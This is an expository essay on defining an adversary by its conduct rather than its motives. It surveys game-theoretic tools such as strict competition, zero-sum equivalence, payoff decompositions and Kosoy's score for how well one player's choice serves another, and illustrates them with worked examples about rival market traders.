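# Defining an adversary by behaviour rather than by motives

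## Whose goals a definition of an adversary can leave out

An adversary, in ordinary speech and in game theory, conflict studies and computer security, is a party that acts against another party. Some writers define an adversary by its motives, as a party that intends harm or pursues a goal it can reach only if the other party fails. Others define it by the action it took, the actions it could have taken instead, and the difference its choice made to something the other party cares about. This second kind of definition, which leaves out the actor's mental states, is a *behavioural definition*. People use one when they cannot inspect the actor's motives, or when the actor may have none, as with a foreign ministry, a rival firm, a colony of ants or a computer program. Such a definition is difficult to write because much innocent conduct also leaves someone worse off, and the definition has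 to distinguish it from hostile conduct without referring to motives.

Official definitions mix behaviour and motives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects three definitions in its glossary entry *adversary*. One covers a person, group, organization or government that either conducts detrimental activities or intends to, so a group that does damage without meaning to qualifies. Another covers anyone who lacks authorisation to access or modify some information, even a passer-by who doesn't know the information exists. The third concerns generators of random bits for cryptography and requires a malicious entity whose goal is to determine, guess or influence the output. The IADC Lexicon's *Adversary* repeats the conduct-or-intent wording and adds that an adversary may intend harm without being capable of it.

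### Agents, strategies and payoffs

Game theory supplies most of the vocabulary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, with a set of pure strategies and a payoff function for each. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy specifies what the player does whenever they have to choose. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. A *payoff*, which most sources call utility, is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. The players' strategies together determine the outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that perhaps none of them intended it. For example, two drivers who each take a quiet road to avoid traffic can cause a jam there.

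Judging someone's conduct adds some roles to this. The *actor* is the agent whose conduct is in question, and the *affected party* is the agent toward whom the actor may be adversarial. The *assessor* is whoever applies the definition, such as a referee, a regulator, a historian or, often, the affected party itself. The assessor needs a *measure*, the quantity used to judge the conduct, and a *baseline*, the alternative course of events to compare with the actual one. For a shopkeeper whose neighbour has cut prices, the measure might be her weekly takings and the baseline what would have happened had he left his prices alone. The measure usually depends on the affected party's goals. If nobody knows these, the assessor has to use something else in their place.

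### Three places where goals can enter

A definition of an adversary can refer to the actor's own aims, the actor's beliefs about what the affected party wants, and the assessor's knowledge of what the affected party wants. It can leave out any one of these and keep the other two, so saying that a definition ignores goals doesn't specify whose goals are meant, or according to whom.

Suppose a bidder at a series of auctions has obtained a collector's wish list, and outbids the collector on every item on the list and on nothing else. Nobody knows who pays the bidder, or whether the bidder has any use for the items. An assessor who has also seen the list can still judge the conduct from what the bidder knew and what the collector wanted, without knowing the bidder's own aims. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, leave out the other party's aims in a similar way. Their model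 has a single payoff function, that of an agent facing an unknown environment, and a number β that governs how the environment reacts to the agent's strategy. They call the environment friendly when β is positive, because it then shifts toward outcomes that raise the agent's payoff, and adversarial when β is negative, because it then shifts toward outcomes that lower that payoff. Apart from a penalty for departing from its usual behaviour, the model has no term for what the environment itself gains or loses.

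A definition can leave out what the actor believes about the other party and still take account of the actor's own aims. Suppose a mill tips dye into a river although a free drain runs past its back door, and its owner has never heard of the trout farm downstream. An assessor who knows the mill's costs and the farm's losses can see that the mill did great damage and gained nothing by it, whatever the owner knew. *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička, uses a definition of this kind, with the total payoff of the whole group as the measure. It defines an action as adversarial if the actor had an alternative that would have left the group much better off at little or no cost to the actor. The actor's knowledge matters only for the narrower class of *intentionally* adversarial actions, in which the actor was aware that such an alternative existed.

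An assessor can measure how much one person restricts another's options without knowing what the other person wants. Suppose a park-keeper watches a man run ahead of another visitor and shut each gate before she reaches it. The man may know which gate she wants and admit that he is trying to spoil her afternoon, but the keeper can count the open gates without knowing her goal. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes opponents in a dungeon game that behave similarly. Each opponent picks moves that lower the player's *empowerment*, a measure in bits of how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. The player has to reach a particular tile to win, but the opponent's decision rule doesn't refer to the tile, so it leaves out the actor's beliefs about the player's goals. An assessor could also score the opponent by its effect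 on empowerment without knowing that the tile matters.

Most behavioural tests omit more than one of the three. None of the tests in the table below requires knowing what the actor thinks the affected party's goals are, which is needed only to show that the actor did harm knowingly. The tests differ in whether they use the actor's payoffs, which represent its aims, and in whether the assessor must know the affected party's payoffs. The last row gives a rule that the affected party, acting as assessor, can use to make its own choice.

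| Question | Needs the actor's payoffs | Needs the affected party's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two parties rank the outcomes in opposite orders? | Yes | Yes |
| How bad was the result, among those the actor could have brought about? | No | Yes |
| Did the actor give something up by doing the harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the harm change when the affected party changes its strategy? | No | Yes |
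| Did the actor shrink what the affected party is able to do? | No | No |
| What is the affected party's best choice if the actor does its worst? | No | Yes |

### Defining the relation by mental states

The contrasting approach defines an adversarial relation by what the agents believe, want and intend. In *An Adversarial Environment Model for Bounded Rational Agents in Zero-Sum Interactions*, Zuckerman, Kraus and colleagues (2007) presented what they believed was the first formal model of this kind. It builds on belief-desire-intention models, which describe an agent by those three mental states and which researchers had until then applied mainly to teamwork. The model covers zero-sum settings, where the payoffs of all the agents add up to zero and only one agent can succeed. Later papers, including *The adversarial activity model for bounded rational agents* (2012), call it the Adversarial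 Activity model.

On this model, an agent is in an adversarial environment when it intends that its own goal come about, believes that its goal and its opponent's are in full conflict, believes that the opponent intends to achieve the conflicting goal, and has some beliefs about the opponent's profile. The profile covers weaknesses, abilities, trustworthiness and anything else worth knowing. Formally, two goals are in full conflict when at least one of the agents has an action that, if it achieves that agent's goal, leaves the other with no action that can achieve its own. The model includes the condition about the opponent's intention because an opponent might have a conflicting goal but not yet have decided whether to pursue it.

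All four conditions describe the mind of one agent, including its beliefs about its opponent. But Zuckerman and colleagues restrict the model to settings in which every agent is an adversary, so each side has to meet the conditions with respect to the other. They give the example of a parent playing Connect Four with a child, which fails this requirement. The child wants to win, understands that only one of them can, and believes that the parent is trying to win too. The parent is playing to amuse the child or to teach some strategy, so only the child is in an adversarial environment. Yet every move might match one in a hard-fought game between strangers, and a behavioural definition based only on the record of moves would classify the two games the same way.

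The model includes six axioms of conduct, offered as advice for building players rather than as criteria for recognising them. An agent should take a winning move when it has one. It should block a move that would greatly benefit the opponent, even if blocking doesn't advance its own goal. It may make a move that looks inferior if it foresees a chain of replies ending in a large gain. It may also make moves that draw out information about the opponent and, with three or more players, form temporary alliances. If none of these applies, it should play the move with the highest estimated value. For an agent with unlimited computing power and exact payoffs, facing one equally perfect opponent, the axioms lead to moves as good as those of minimax search, the classical method that assumes the opponent always makes its best reply. They can improve play only for agents whose estimates are rough,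 such as casual Connect Four players.

Zuckerman and colleagues studied how people play by collecting the records of 123 Connect Four games played by email, of which the first player won 57 and the second player won 66. A program searched three moves ahead and compared each of the second player's moves with the best one it could find. The second player's worst move fell short of the best available by an average of 17.62 points in games that player lost and 12.02 points in games that player won. The researchers then averaged the three largest shortfalls in each game. They reported that this average was between 4 and 11.5 points in 83% of the second player's wins, larger in 12% and smaller in 5%, and concluded that a few moderately inferior-looking moves help. The inference is shaky because these percentages appear to be shares of all the wins. The researchers describe some of them as rates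 of winning, but the three add up to 100. Without the corresponding shares of the losses, they cannot show that such play improves anyone's chances.

The counts of blocking moves are more relevant to a definition of adversarial conduct, since blocking is the plainest way to act against another player. The second player blocked at least once in 83% of the games, and averaged 2.8 blocks in the games it lost and 1.5 in the games it won. Frequent blocking seems to have been a sign of being under pressure, so it would be a poor measure of how badly a player wanted the other to lose.

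In *An Empirical Investigation of the Adversarial Activity Model* (2008), Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein tested the axioms in a Connect Four tournament between programs. For each of six methods of evaluating a position, they built one player with the axioms and one without. Each player played 198 games, meeting all the others at several search depths. All six methods did better with the axioms, though the crudest gained only a little. In six-player games of Risk, a board game of conquest, the axioms raised one program's share of wins from 11.79% to 26.84% over 1,741 games.

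That is decent evidence that the axioms are good advice. It is much weaker evidence that the four conditions identify adversaries, because neither study observed a mental state. The 2007 paper matches Connect Four to the conditions by assuming that a player intends to win and believes the opponent intends to win too. Its wording on knowledge of the opponent is "we hope it has some". The restriction to zero-sum settings is another limit, and the 2007 paper leaves other settings to future work. Rehák and colleagues had already objected to an earlier definition of adversaries by "opposite goals", because agents in an open system usually share some goals and may be adversarial only over certain issues or for a certain time.

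### As-if claims

The supposition about Connect Four players is reasonable. People who sign up to a site with a ranking table mostly do try to win, and assuming so predicts their moves fairly well. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) builds a theory of belief and desire on this kind of success. One can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set hour, or by taking what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. This means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The method works on people nearly all the time. It also works, in a limited way, on a thermostat that "believes" the room is warm enough, and Dennett describes an electrician who protected a water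 pump from lightning by reasoning about which path to ground the lightning would prefer.

A modest use of this method is to make an *as-if claim* about an actor, which is the claim that it behaves as it would if it had a given aim, without claiming that it has that aim. An opponent in the dungeon game is hostile in this sense if it makes the moves we would expect from something that wanted to hem the player in.

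Such claims can be made about anything unless something constrains them, as an example from Dennett shows. One could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The prediction that it will stay put always comes true, but it is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. A landslide that closes the road to market behaves, in the same empty sense, as if it wanted the villagers to go hungry. An assessor who means the claim seriously must derive a new prediction from it, such as that if the villagers open another road, something will close that one too. The prediction need not be exact. Dennett observes that a chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so knowing that the player wants to win narrows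 the options even when it does not identify the move.

Different aims can also predict the same conduct, as greed and malice often do. Dennett accepts that rival interpretations of a person may do about equally well, with nothing further to decide between them. A trader who undercuts a competitor acts as if he wanted her customers, and equally as if he wanted her out of business. The assessor can learn more only from a choice where the two aims would lead the trader to act differently.

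Dennett goes beyond as-if claims. He thinks it is hopeless to try to separate things that really have beliefs and desires from things that people merely treat as if they had them. For him, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, and the patterns that make the method work are objective facts, whether or not anyone looks for them. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he is more reserved and treats the matter as a pragmatic one, to be settled without reference to whether the object really has beliefs. As-if claims need only this reserved version. A reader convinced by the 1981 paper will readily go from calling a system as-if hostile to calling it hostile, but a reader who takes an intention to be a particular state of the brain will be much more reluctant to do so. People also dispute whether motives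 should count at all in calling someone an adversary.

### Four options for the actor

A similar disagreement about payoffs affects what a behavioural definition may mention. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want psychological explanations of choice should interpret preferences behaviourally. If so, a definition can refer to the actor's payoffs and still be behavioural, since the payoffs summarise what the actor chooses.

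Taken to its limit, though, this reading implies that no one can make themselves worse off by harming someone else. If a man spends his savings on ruining a rival, then on this reading his choice shows that he valued the ruin more than the savings. An assessor who wants to count him as worse off must therefore measure his payoff by something narrower, such as money, territory or health, and leave out any satisfaction he takes in the rival's ruin.

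The payoffs in the following example are of this narrower kind. Two traders have stalls in the same market square. One of them, the actor, has four options. He can help the other trader by sending customers to her, ignore her, compete by cutting his prices, or wreck the day's trade by blocking the entrance to the square. The numbers are each trader's profit for the day.

| Actor's option | Payoff to the affected party | Payoff to the actor |
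|---|---|---|
| Help | 8 | 3 |
| Ignore | 5 | 4 |
| Compete | 2 | 6 |
| Wreck | 0 | 2 |

Strictly speaking, this is only part of a game, because the affected party's strategy is fixed in the table and only the other party's varies.

It is not obvious which of the four options is adversarial. Wreck leaves her with nothing, but it is also the worst option for the actor, who may have done it by accident, for example by parking his cart badly. Compete leaves her with 3 less than ignore would and 6 less than help would, but a trader who cared only about profit would choose it. Even ignore leaves her with 3 less than help would, while the actor gains 1.

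## Checking whether the two parties' interests are opposed

Before judging any of these options, an assessor can check how far the two traders' interests are opposed. The extreme case is a two-person game in which whatever one player prefers, the other disprefers. Game theorists call such a game *strictly competitive*. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, write the condition in terms of the players' payoffs, u₁ and u₂. For any two outcomes σ and τ,

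u₁(σ) ≥ u₁(τ) if and only if u₂(σ) ≤ u₂(τ).

In a strictly competitive game, if one player gains from a change of outcome, the other loses, and if one is indifferent, so is the other. A *zero-sum* game is a strictly competitive game in which the two payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, as in chess if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Khan and colleagues also call strictly competitive games "adversarial", but they use the word to describe the payoffs, not the players' behaviour.

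### What the payoffs have to measure

Whether payoffs add up to zero depends partly on how someone chose to write them down. In game theory, payoffs represent a player's preferences among outcomes and among gambles over outcomes. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves those preferences unchanged. The LessWrong post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* illustrates this with matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each say heads or tails, Alice wins if they match, and Bob wins if they don't. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the payoffs always add up to 1. If we multiply Alice's payoffs by 100, they add up to 100 when she wins and to 1 when Bob does, yet neither player has any reason to play differently. If we plot each outcome with Alice's payoff on one axis and Bob's on the other, the points lie on a downward-sloping line both before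 and after the rescaling.

Measuring payoffs in money can also make two parties' interests look completely opposed when they are not. Suppose two heirs must either split £100 equally or toss a coin for all of it. The money adds up to £100 either way. But if each heir's payoff is the square root of the money received, because the first pounds matter most, the split is worth about 7.1 to each of them and the coin toss only 5 on average, so they share an interest in avoiding the toss. An assessor can therefore use profits as payoffs, as in the example of the two traders, only if both traders care about their average profit and not about the risk.

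### Why gambles matter

Two players can rank all the sure outcomes in opposite orders and still share an interest. Suppose an actor can leave a competitor's clients alone, poach a small client or poach a large one. The actor's payoffs are 0, 1 and 10, and the competitor's are 0, −1 and −2, so they rank the options in opposite orders. But if the actor poaches the large client with a probability of 45% and otherwise leaves the clients alone, the expected payoffs are 4.5 and −0.9. Both players prefer this gamble to the actor poaching the small client for certain.

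Khan and colleagues warn for this reason that a game whose sure outcomes meet the condition generally stops meeting it once the players can use mixed strategies. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines the condition for pure strategies only, which admits more games. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, dismiss that wider class as of no interest. That seems too quick for someone judging conduct, since plenty of actors never choose at random. But most real acts have uncertain results. An actor who tries to poach the large client with a 45% chance of success faces the same kind of gamble as a player using a mixed strategy.

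### The equivalence theorem

If the condition does hold for mixed strategies, strictly competitive games turn out to be zero-sum games written on different scales. Luce and Raiffa relied on this in 1957 to justify discussing only zero-sum games, and Aumann sketched it in a survey of 1987. Adler and colleagues complained in 2009 that they knew of no proof, and supplied two for games with finitely many strategies. In such a game, strict competition means that

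u₂ = −αu₁ + β, for some positive number α and some number β.

Their short combinatorial proof uses two tables. One gives the actor's payoff at each combination of pure strategies, and the other gives the affected party's loss, which is her payoff with the sign reversed. Strict competition means that the payoff and the loss always rise and fall together.

1. The actor's highest payoff and the affected party's highest loss must occur in the same cells. Otherwise the players could move between two cells in a way that raised one number without raising the other. The same holds for the lowest payoff and the lowest loss.
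2. Rescale each table so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. This changes nobody's preferences, so the game is still strictly competitive.
3. Suppose the rescaled tables differ somewhere. Pick the cell where the gap between them is largest. The actor's payoff there lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the tables agree wherever an entry is 0 or 1.
4. Let the players mix between the strategies that produce the actor's worst cell and those that produce the best one. As the probability of the latter rises from 0 to 1, the actor's expected payoff moves smoothly from 0 to 1. At some point it equals the payoff in the cell with the largest gap.
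5. The actor is then indifferent between the mixture and that cell, so the affected party must be indifferent too. This requires the average gap over the mixture to equal the largest gap. But the mixture gives some weight to the best cell, where the gap is zero, so the average must be smaller. The supposition was therefore false, and the rescaled tables are identical.

Adler and colleagues point out that the result is easy to prove if the players' preferences are opposed over every possible lottery. The theorem assumes opposition only over lotteries in which each player randomises independently. This is the right assumption for opponents, who usually cannot coordinate their gambles.

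Khan and colleagues extended the theorem to any two-person game in which a mixture of two strategies is itself a strategy and each player's payoff is linear in such mixtures. They used a 1978 result by Fishburn and Roberts, which shows that if two payoff functions of this kind rank all outcomes identically, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. In a strictly competitive game, u₂ and −u₁ rank the outcomes identically, so u₂ must be a positive multiple of −u₁ plus a constant.

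The theorem doesn't extend to larger groups. As the LessWrong post notes, any two-player game can become part of a three-player zero-sum game. The third player only has to receive minus the sum of the other two payoffs. So even if a market is zero-sum among all its buyers and sellers, we can't infer from this whether two particular sellers are opposed.

### Applying the check to the traders

Following the proof, the assessor uses the highest and lowest entries to rescale the actor's payoffs and the affected party's losses from 0 to 1, then compares them cell by cell. *General Matching Games* (2025) uses the same entries to turn strictly competitive games into zero-sum ones, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of cells.

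The traders fail the check before any rescaling. Wrecking the day's trade leaves her with 0 and him with 2, and both would prefer any of the other three options. One pair of outcomes that both traders rank in the same order is enough to show that the game is not strictly competitive. To show that it was, the assessor would also have to check the outcomes that the female trader could bring about by changing her own strategy.

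If we remove "wreck", he prefers compete to ignore and ignore to help, and she prefers the reverse. But his payoffs for help, ignore and compete rescale to 0, ⅓ and 1, while her losses rescale to 0, ½ and 1. Because these values differ at "ignore", both traders could do better on average if he mixed helping and competing. If he helped on 55% of days and competed on the rest, he would average 4.35 and she would average 5.3, which is more than either gets when he ignores her. If competing earned him 5 instead of 6, the rescaled values would match exactly, and her payoff would equal 17 minus three times his.

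In a strictly competitive game, whatever harms one player benefits the other, so a player who wants to win and a player who wants to hurt the opponent choose the same moves. That makes it sensible to plan for the worst, but no option resembles "wreck", which also harms the player who chooses it. Hostility is therefore hardest to infer from conduct in the games that people usually cite as models of conflict.

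### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Most situations lie between full conflict and full agreement. Bacharach (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games*, presents zero-sum games as an extreme case and a historical starting point for game theory. The Nobel Prize (2005) background paper describes how Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) turned attention away from such games. For the cases in between, an assessor can measure how much of a game is conflict. One crude measure is the correlation between the two parties' payoffs. Another approach is to divide the payoffs into a part the parties share and a part over which they are opposed.

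In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) split the players' payoffs into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part. If the payoffs at some outcome are A and B, the common-interest part gives each player (A + B)/2. The zero-sum part gives the first player (A − B)/2 and the second (B − A)/2. Adding the two parts gives back A and B.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors each take a cart either to the airport, where there are 80 customers, or to the beach, where there are 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

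| Player 1, player 2 | Profits | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $400 in total. They could make $680 if player 2 went to the airport. By going to the beach instead, player 2 gains $20 and costs player 1 $300. This looks hostile, but the $20 gain is enough to explain it.

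Kalai and Kalai use the split to propose a fair agreement. The players choose the best outcome of the common-interest part, worth $340 to each, and then adjust for their relative strength by the amount that good play in the zero-sum part would produce, which is $100 in player 1's favour. Player 1 takes the beach and pays player 2 $160 to stay at the airport, which leaves player 1 with $440 and player 2 with $240. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes the zero-sum part as a hypothetical contest in which each player tries to show by how much they could outplay the other.

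For the traders, the common-interest part is 5.5 for help, 4.5 for ignore, 4 for compete and 1 for wreck. The actor's share of the zero-sum part is −2.5 for help, −0.5 for ignore, 2 for compete and 1 for wreck. Wrecking is by far the worst option for the pair, but the actor does better on the zero-sum part by wrecking than by ignoring, because he ends up 2 ahead of the other trader instead of 1 behind. A trader who cared only about being ahead would rather wreck than ignore, even though wrecking halves his profit.

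The split is seriously limited because it adds one person's payoff to another's. In the version of matching pennies where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the common-interest part is ½ at every outcome, so the players have no shared goal. If Alice's payoffs are multiplied by 100, the common-interest part becomes 50 when the coins match and ½ when they don't. The players now appear to share a strong interest in matching, though their preferences are unchanged and still completely opposed. Kalai and Kalai avoid this problem by restricting their solution to people who can pay each other and who value outcomes at their worth in money. An assessor who measures one party's payoff in territory and the other's in lives has no such common unit.

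### Potential and harmonic games

Another way of splitting a game uses only what each player could gain by changing strategy while the others stay put. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, divide any finite game into three parts:

- The *nonstrategic* part contains payoffs that a player receives whatever that player does, because they depend only on what the others do.
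- The *potential* part behaves like a common-interest game. A single function, called the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player changes strategy.
- The *harmonic* part contains the conflict. In the simplest version, if we take any outcome and add up what every player would gain or lose by each possible switch, the total is zero.

Matching pennies is a harmonic game. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, then at every outcome the loser would gain 2 by switching and the winner would lose 2. A game with no harmonic part always has at least one combination of pure strategies from which no player gains by switching alone (a pure *Nash equilibrium*), but harmonic games almost never have one.

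Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, also separate out games that are equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. They call two games equivalent if every player's gains from switching actions are the same in both. For example, suppose two players each pick 0 or 1, and each receives their own number minus the other's. The payoffs always add up to zero, so the players' interests are opposed. But each player gains 1 by switching from 0 to 1, whatever the other does, so the sum of the two numbers is a potential. The game is therefore also equivalent to one in which both players receive that sum.

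Because of this overlap, *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) argues that harmonic games, not zero-sum games, are the true complement of potential games and correctly capture conflicting interests. That may be right about incentives, since in a harmonic game a move that suits one player gives another a reason to move away. But the conclusion doesn't carry over to adversaries. In the number-picking game, each player's choice of 1 lowers the other's payoff by a full point, but the harmonic part is zero because that whole loss falls into the nonstrategic part. The traders are a plainer case, because her strategy is fixed. All the harm he can do her is therefore nonstrategic, and his own profit is a potential for the game. A measure of conflict based on the harmonic part would be zero even if he blocked the square every day.

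### Whether opposed interests show in play

It might be possible to detect opposed interests from how people play, without knowing their payoffs. Legacci and colleagues studied players who repeat a harmonic game and gradually shift towards the strategies that would have given the highest payoffs so far. In a continuous-time model, play never settles and keeps returning close to where it started. In the more realistic version with separate rounds, the players can end up in a perpetual cycle. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulations of randomly generated games, each scored by how close it was to having a potential. Learning rarely settled in games that scored below 0.4 and usually settled in games that scored above 0.6.

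But the pattern depends on how the players learn. Legacci and colleagues also showed that if the players act partly on a forecast of the next round, play in any harmonic game converges to an equilibrium from any starting point. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that this convergence is fast under a mild condition on the game, with a bound on the distance to equilibrium that shrinks by a fixed proportion each round. It also proves that without the forecast, play moves away from equilibrium in harmonic games built from pairwise interactions. The same payoffs can therefore produce endless cycling or a quick settlement, so an assessor who sees two parties settle down cannot infer that their interests agree.

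The check therefore requires both parties' payoffs, and even a clear result describes their incentives, not their conduct. Two candidates for a single post have completely opposed interests if all that counts is who gets it. One might forge a letter withdrawing the other's application, or might call to warn the other that the interview has been moved earlier. The payoffs are the same in both cases. Conversely, the two traders share an interest in keeping the square open, but one of them can still block it.

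## Scoring conduct against what the actor could have done

An assessor can distinguish the candidate who forges a letter from the one who makes a helpful call by comparing what each did with what each could have done instead. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked in an online discussion how to measure one player's alignment with another in a game. He took games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number as one extreme, and games in which their payoffs are identical as the other. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied with a score that rates a player's conduct without using that player's own payoffs.

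### Kosoy's score

To calculate the score, hold the affected party's strategy fixed and work out her expected payoff under every strategy the actor could have used. If U is her payoff under the strategy he did use, and L and H are the lowest and highest payoffs he could have caused, the score is

(U − L) / (H − L).

An actor scores 0 if he does the worst he can to her and 1 if he does the best he can for her. For the two traders, L is 0 and H is 8, so helping scores 1, ignoring 0.625, competing 0.25 and wrecking 0. If he helps on half the days and wrecks on the other half, he scores 0.5.

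Rescaling her payoffs doesn't change the score, so the score doesn't need the common unit that Kalai and Kalai's split requires. But it also ignores how much is at stake. An actor who takes the option that is worst for her scores 0, whether that option costs her a penny or ruins her.

The best-known test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two arrested partners each choose to stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both inform, each gets 1. If only one informs, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the affected party stays silent, she gets 3 when the actor also stays silent and 0 when he informs. If she informs, she gets 5 when he stays silent and 1 when he informs. Either way, informing is the worst he can do to her, so it scores 0, while staying silent scores 1.

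A player can also score 1 in a zero-sum game by deliberately losing. This surprised one participant in the discussion, who had associated such games with complete misalignment. The score reaches 0 in a zero-sum game only if the actor plays to win, or as though he wanted to. The score therefore distinguishes the two candidates even though their payoffs are the same.

The score is undefined in matching pennies. At equilibrium each player says heads half the time, so the affected party wins half the time whatever the actor does. H therefore equals L, and the score is 0 divided by 0. Kosoy repairs this by switching to a game in which the actor chooses after seeing the other player's strategy. This works in matching pennies only if he sees whether she has said heads or tails, since knowing that she chooses at random would leave him as powerless as before. With that information he can always win,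 which scores 0, or always let her win, which scores 1. But the real actor had no such information, so the repaired score compares his conduct with options he never had.

Another participant proposed a score of 1 whenever the actor cannot affect the other party's payoff, because he then cannot act against her interests. The reply was that he cannot serve them either, so 0 would be just as reasonable. Leaving the score undefined seems best, at least when nobody else's conduct is involved.

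### Rival proposals

Several participants preferred to measure the game itself. One suggested the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 1 when the payoffs are identical. Turner had already considered this and had three objections:

- Correlation gives both players the same number, although one may be well disposed toward another who does nothing in return.
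- It takes no account of how the players behave. With the payoffs above, the correlation in the prisoner's dilemma is about −0.69 whether both prisoners stay silent or both inform.
- It gives every outcome equal weight, including outcomes that no sensible player would bring about.

Turner's own example of the third problem is weak, because the correlation in it is still about 0.93 and both players rank its outcomes in the same order. The traders illustrate the problem better. If the actor can only help, ignore or compete, the correlation between his profits and hers is about −0.98. Adding "wreck", his least profitable option, moves the correlation to about −0.01, which makes the traders' strongly opposed interests look unrelated.

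Another proposal marks the best outcome for each player given each choice the other could make, then counts the outcomes marked for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has two marked outcomes and they share one, so each counts as 50% aligned with the other. But it is odd to treat the shared outcome as evidence of agreement, because in it both players inform and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

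A third proposal ranks the actor's options twice, by how good they are for him and by how good they are for the affected party, assuming that she replies to his choice. The more similar the rankings, the better aligned he is with her. Unlike correlation, this measure can give the two players different results. Suppose Alice picks a number x and Bob picks a number y, then Alice receives x + y and Bob receives y − x. Raising y helps both players, so Bob is perfectly aligned with Alice. Raising x helps Alice but hurts Bob, so she is completely misaligned with him.

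In the prisoner's dilemma the rankings are exactly opposed, and the proposer argued that they should remain so even if both players used a theory of rational choice that led them to cooperate. Someone who steals from a weak neighbour, and stops once the neighbour is strong enough to steal back, has not become any better disposed. This is a sensible way to measure incentives, but Kosoy's score would rise from 0 to 1 when the stealing stopped, because the neighbour would no longer be losing anything. An assessor should look at incentives to decide whether the neighbour needs a lock, but judging whether the conduct was adversarial requires a measure that changes when the conduct does.

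### Whether the score rates an act or an agent

One participant objected that Kosoy's score does not address Turner's question. Calling an agent aligned usually means that it would tend to act in our interests across many situations, while the score rates one strategy in one game. We could treat everything the agent ever does as a single game and its whole way of behaving as a single strategy. But the objector said that asking for a high score would then just mean asking for the agent's behaviour to turn out well for us, and the formula would add nothing.

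The second half of this objection is too strong. Suppose a neighbour could have left a shopkeeper with anything from £5 to £6, and left her with £6. A wholesaler could have left her with anything from £0 to £50, and left her with £10. The wholesaler left her with more, but he scores only 0.2 while the neighbour scores 1, because the formula also compares what each of them did with what they could have done.

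Treating a longer period as one game can also change the verdict. Suppose that the first trader can leave the other with anything from 0 to 8 on each of nine ordinary days, and with anything from 0 to 800 on the tenth, the day of the annual fair. He leaves her with 8 on each ordinary day, then blocks the square on the tenth and leaves her with 0. His daily scores average 0.9, but his score for the whole period is about 0.08, because he has left her with 72 out of a possible 872.

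The same example supports the first half of the objection. An assessor who scored the trader on the ninth evening would have given him a perfect 1 and had no hint of what he would do at the fair. A score based on observed acts can support the claim that those acts were adversarial. But calling the trader an adversary also implies something about how he will act next, and the assessor needs evidence from other situations to support that.

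The objector suggested adding an assumption about incentives, and Kosoy had allowed for one. If we assume the actor does whatever is best for himself, then whenever his choice matters, he will score 0 in a zero-sum game and 1 in a game with identical payoffs. The trader would compete and score 0.25. This version is closer to what Turner asked for, but it requires knowing the actor's payoffs and no longer depends on what he did.

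### Which alternatives count

The score depends heavily on which options the assessor includes. If the trader could also have set fire to the other stall, leaving its owner with −40, blocking the square would score 0.83 instead of 0. The same conduct therefore scores higher when the actor could have done something worse. If the trader could have given the owner his savings, leaving her with 80, even sending her customers would score only 0.1.

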